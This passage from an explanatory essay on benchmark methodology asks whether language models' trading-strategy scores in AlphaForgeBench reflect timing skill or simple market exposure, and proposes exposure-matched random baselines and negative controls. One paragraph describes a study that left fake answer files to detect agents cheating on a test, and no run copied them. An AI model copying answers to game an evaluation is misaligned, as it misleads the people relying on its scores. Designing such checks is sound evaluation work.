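| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.751 | 0.388 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.748 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.741 | 0.342 | 0.352 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.738 | 0.378 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.722 | 0.449 | 0.503 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.703 | 0.366 | 0.408 |

All six ratios lie between 0.70 and 0.75, and Gemini 3 Pro falls from first place to fifth. However, the averages behind each ratio are uncertain by about 3% to 4% of their value, so the ratios are too close to rank the models. On the constructed questions at a temperature of 0.7, the ratios range from 0.77 to 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro comes second. The ratios suggest that Gemini 3 Pro's higher returns came with roughly proportional risk.

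One objection is that the Sharpe ratio still puts Gemini 3 Pro well ahead. The benchmark calculates this ratio for each strategy before averaging, and an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages. The Sharpe ratio is also supposed to adjust for risk. An investor who always keeps half their money in a share has the same Sharpe ratio as one who always keeps all of it there.

But that holds only when the invested share stays constant, and strategies in AlphaForgeBench move between the asset and cash. Suppose a strategy holds the asset on a random fraction $f$ of days. If the asset's daily return above the risk-free rate has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the strategy's mean is $f\mu$ and its variance is

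$$f\sigma^2+f(1-f)\mu^2\approx f\sigma^2$$

because $\mu^2$ is tiny compared with $\sigma^2$ for daily returns. Its Sharpe ratio is therefore about $\sqrt{f}\,\mu/\sigma$, or $\sqrt{f}$ times the asset's own. If buying and holding has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, random trading has 0.4 when it is invested on a quarter of days and 0.6 when it is invested on 56% of them. A model can thus raise its Sharpe ratio in a rising market just by staying invested for longer. The alpha of random trading is zero on average for any $f$, so the regression doesn't have this problem.

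Averaging over strategies can produce the same effect. Suppose half of one model's strategies and three quarters of a second model's hold the asset throughout, and the rest never buy. If holding returns 20% with a volatility of 25%, and a strategy that never buys scores zero, the averages are as follows.

| | Return | Volatility | Return ÷ volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hold the asset | 10% | 12.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
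| Three quarters hold it | 15% | 18.75% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

This is close to the pattern in AlphaForgeBench, where the ratio of averages barely changes while the Sharpe ratio rises with volatility.

In both examples, the average Sharpe ratio is proportional to the average volatility. The last column of the table of six models applies that rule, starting from DeepSeek V3.2, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.329 and a volatility of 15.5%. For Gemini 3 Pro, with a volatility of 23.7%, the rule gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.503. The actual figure is 0.449, so exposure could explain Gemini 3 Pro's whole lead over DeepSeek V3.2, but the calculation doesn't prove that it does. Volatility is only a rough measure of exposure, since a strategy can also be volatile because it buys when prices are swinging widely.

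### The case for skill

Zhang and colleagues can point to Gemini 3 Pro's lead on both sets of questions, and especially to its large lead when a question gives only a goal. If the model were only good at copying rules into code, we would not expect it to do best on questions that give no rules.

This answers some objections but not the one about exposure. When the question gives every rule, it also largely determines when the strategy is invested. All six models then have a volatility of about 22% and nearly equal Sharpe ratios. When the question gives only a goal, Gemini 3 Pro's volatility rises to 33.4%, while the others range from 14.0% to 21.6%. Its lead appears where models can choose how long to stay invested, which is consistent with both explanations. If we start again from DeepSeek V3.2 and change only exposure, the predicted Sharpe ratio at temperature zero is 0.774, slightly above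 Gemini 3 Pro's actual 0.734. Gemini 3 Pro ranks fourth on the goal-only questions when models are ranked by return divided by volatility.

Gemini 3 Pro's Sharpe ratios on these questions also vary less than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 0.167 compared with 0.219 to 0.303. This could be because many of its strategies came close to buying and holding, which gives the same result whatever the question, or because its designs were consistently good. Its lead on both sets doesn't show which explanation is right, since both sets use the same seven price histories and a habit that raises the Sharpe ratio on one will also raise it on the other.

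Staying invested may be good judgement when prices usually rise in the long run, but an investor can buy and hold without a language model.

The test that would decide is a comparison with random strategies that have the same exposure:

1. For each program and asset, record the days on which the program was invested.
2. Slide this record along the price history by a random number of days, moving whatever runs off the end back to the start. The number of days invested and the lengths of the holdings stay almost the same, but the timing no longer depends on the prices.
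3. Calculate the Sharpe ratio, and repeat 1,000 times.
4. Subtract the average of these random ratios from the program's real one, and rank the models by their average excess.

If Gemini 3 Pro still leads, its strategies choose better times to invest. If all six models have about the same excess, its lead came from exposure. The test uses the existing programs, so it needs no new answers from the models. *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (2025), which tests a way of combining trading signals written by a language model, uses a similar baseline that buys and sells at random but trades about as often as the real strategy and holds for about as long.

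Wang tested share selection in the equivalent way, replacing each share an agent bought or sold with one from a random company in the same sector on the same day. If the agents had no skill, their runs would average the 50th percentile of the random versions. They averaged the 54th, with 7 of the 91 runs above the 95th percentile and 6 below the 5th. When Wang replaced whole portfolios instead, the average was the 48th percentile.

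### Testing for constant errors

An evaluator can combine these checks with the methods for random error.

1. **State the claim and its rivals.** Before the test, write down what the ranking should show and what else could produce the same order.
2. **Add baselines.** Include buying and holding, a simple trading rule and random strategies with equal exposure. In Wang's benchmark, a trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. In a multiple-choice test, the baseline can be guessing or always choosing the same letter.
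3. **Run negative controls.** Remove the information that skill would need and keep everything else. If the scores and their order stay the same, that skill didn't produce them.
4. **Change the prompt, software, author and grader.** Change one at a time, and test whether the gaps between models differ.
5. **Predict a result on new data.** Fix the metric, the assets, the dates and the smallest gap that would count before the data exist.

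The main results of AlphaForgeBench don't include a buy-and-hold baseline, which would also help to check the backtest. On the constructed questions, no model's strategies averaged more than 1.3% a year on Nvidia, although the share price rose more than tenfold during the five years. Without the buy-and-hold return from the same backtest, readers can't tell whether the strategies missed the rise or the test prices didn't contain it. If the prices didn't contain it, exposure to Nvidia can't have earned much in the backtest.

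Wang used a negative control to test whether agents gained anything from reading news. When two models traded with each company's headlines replaced by those of another company, their returns changed by an average of -2.2 points (interval -5.3 to 1.1). With no headlines, the change was -0.3 points (interval -3.4 to 2.7). The agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit.

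Bencsik and colleagues used a different control to detect cheating. They left a file of fake answers where an agent would find it if it searched the computer. An agent that copied the file would have scored above chance against the fake answers, but no run did.

For AlphaForgeBench, the evaluator could shuffle each asset's daily returns and rerun the programs. This keeps the asset's overall rise and volatility but destroys any trends a program could follow. If Gemini 3 Pro led by as much on the shuffled prices, its lead couldn't come from timing.

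The betting experiments show why the last step needs new data. Before the four scored rounds, agents could test their models on a practice year. Across 361 models, the practice score had a correlation of -0.62 with the average score in the scored rounds. Running the practice test again would have ranked the models in the same misleading order. Eight agents trusted the practice results enough to reverse their predictions, and 24 of their 25 reversed bets lost money.

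Running the programs in AlphaForgeBench on prices from after 2025 could help show whether exposure or timing explains the ranking. Neither the models nor the researchers had seen those prices when the models wrote the programs. If exposure explains the ranking, Gemini 3 Pro's strategies should lose more than the others' on assets that fall. If its strategies are better at timing, they should sell before much of the fall and beat random strategies with the same exposure.
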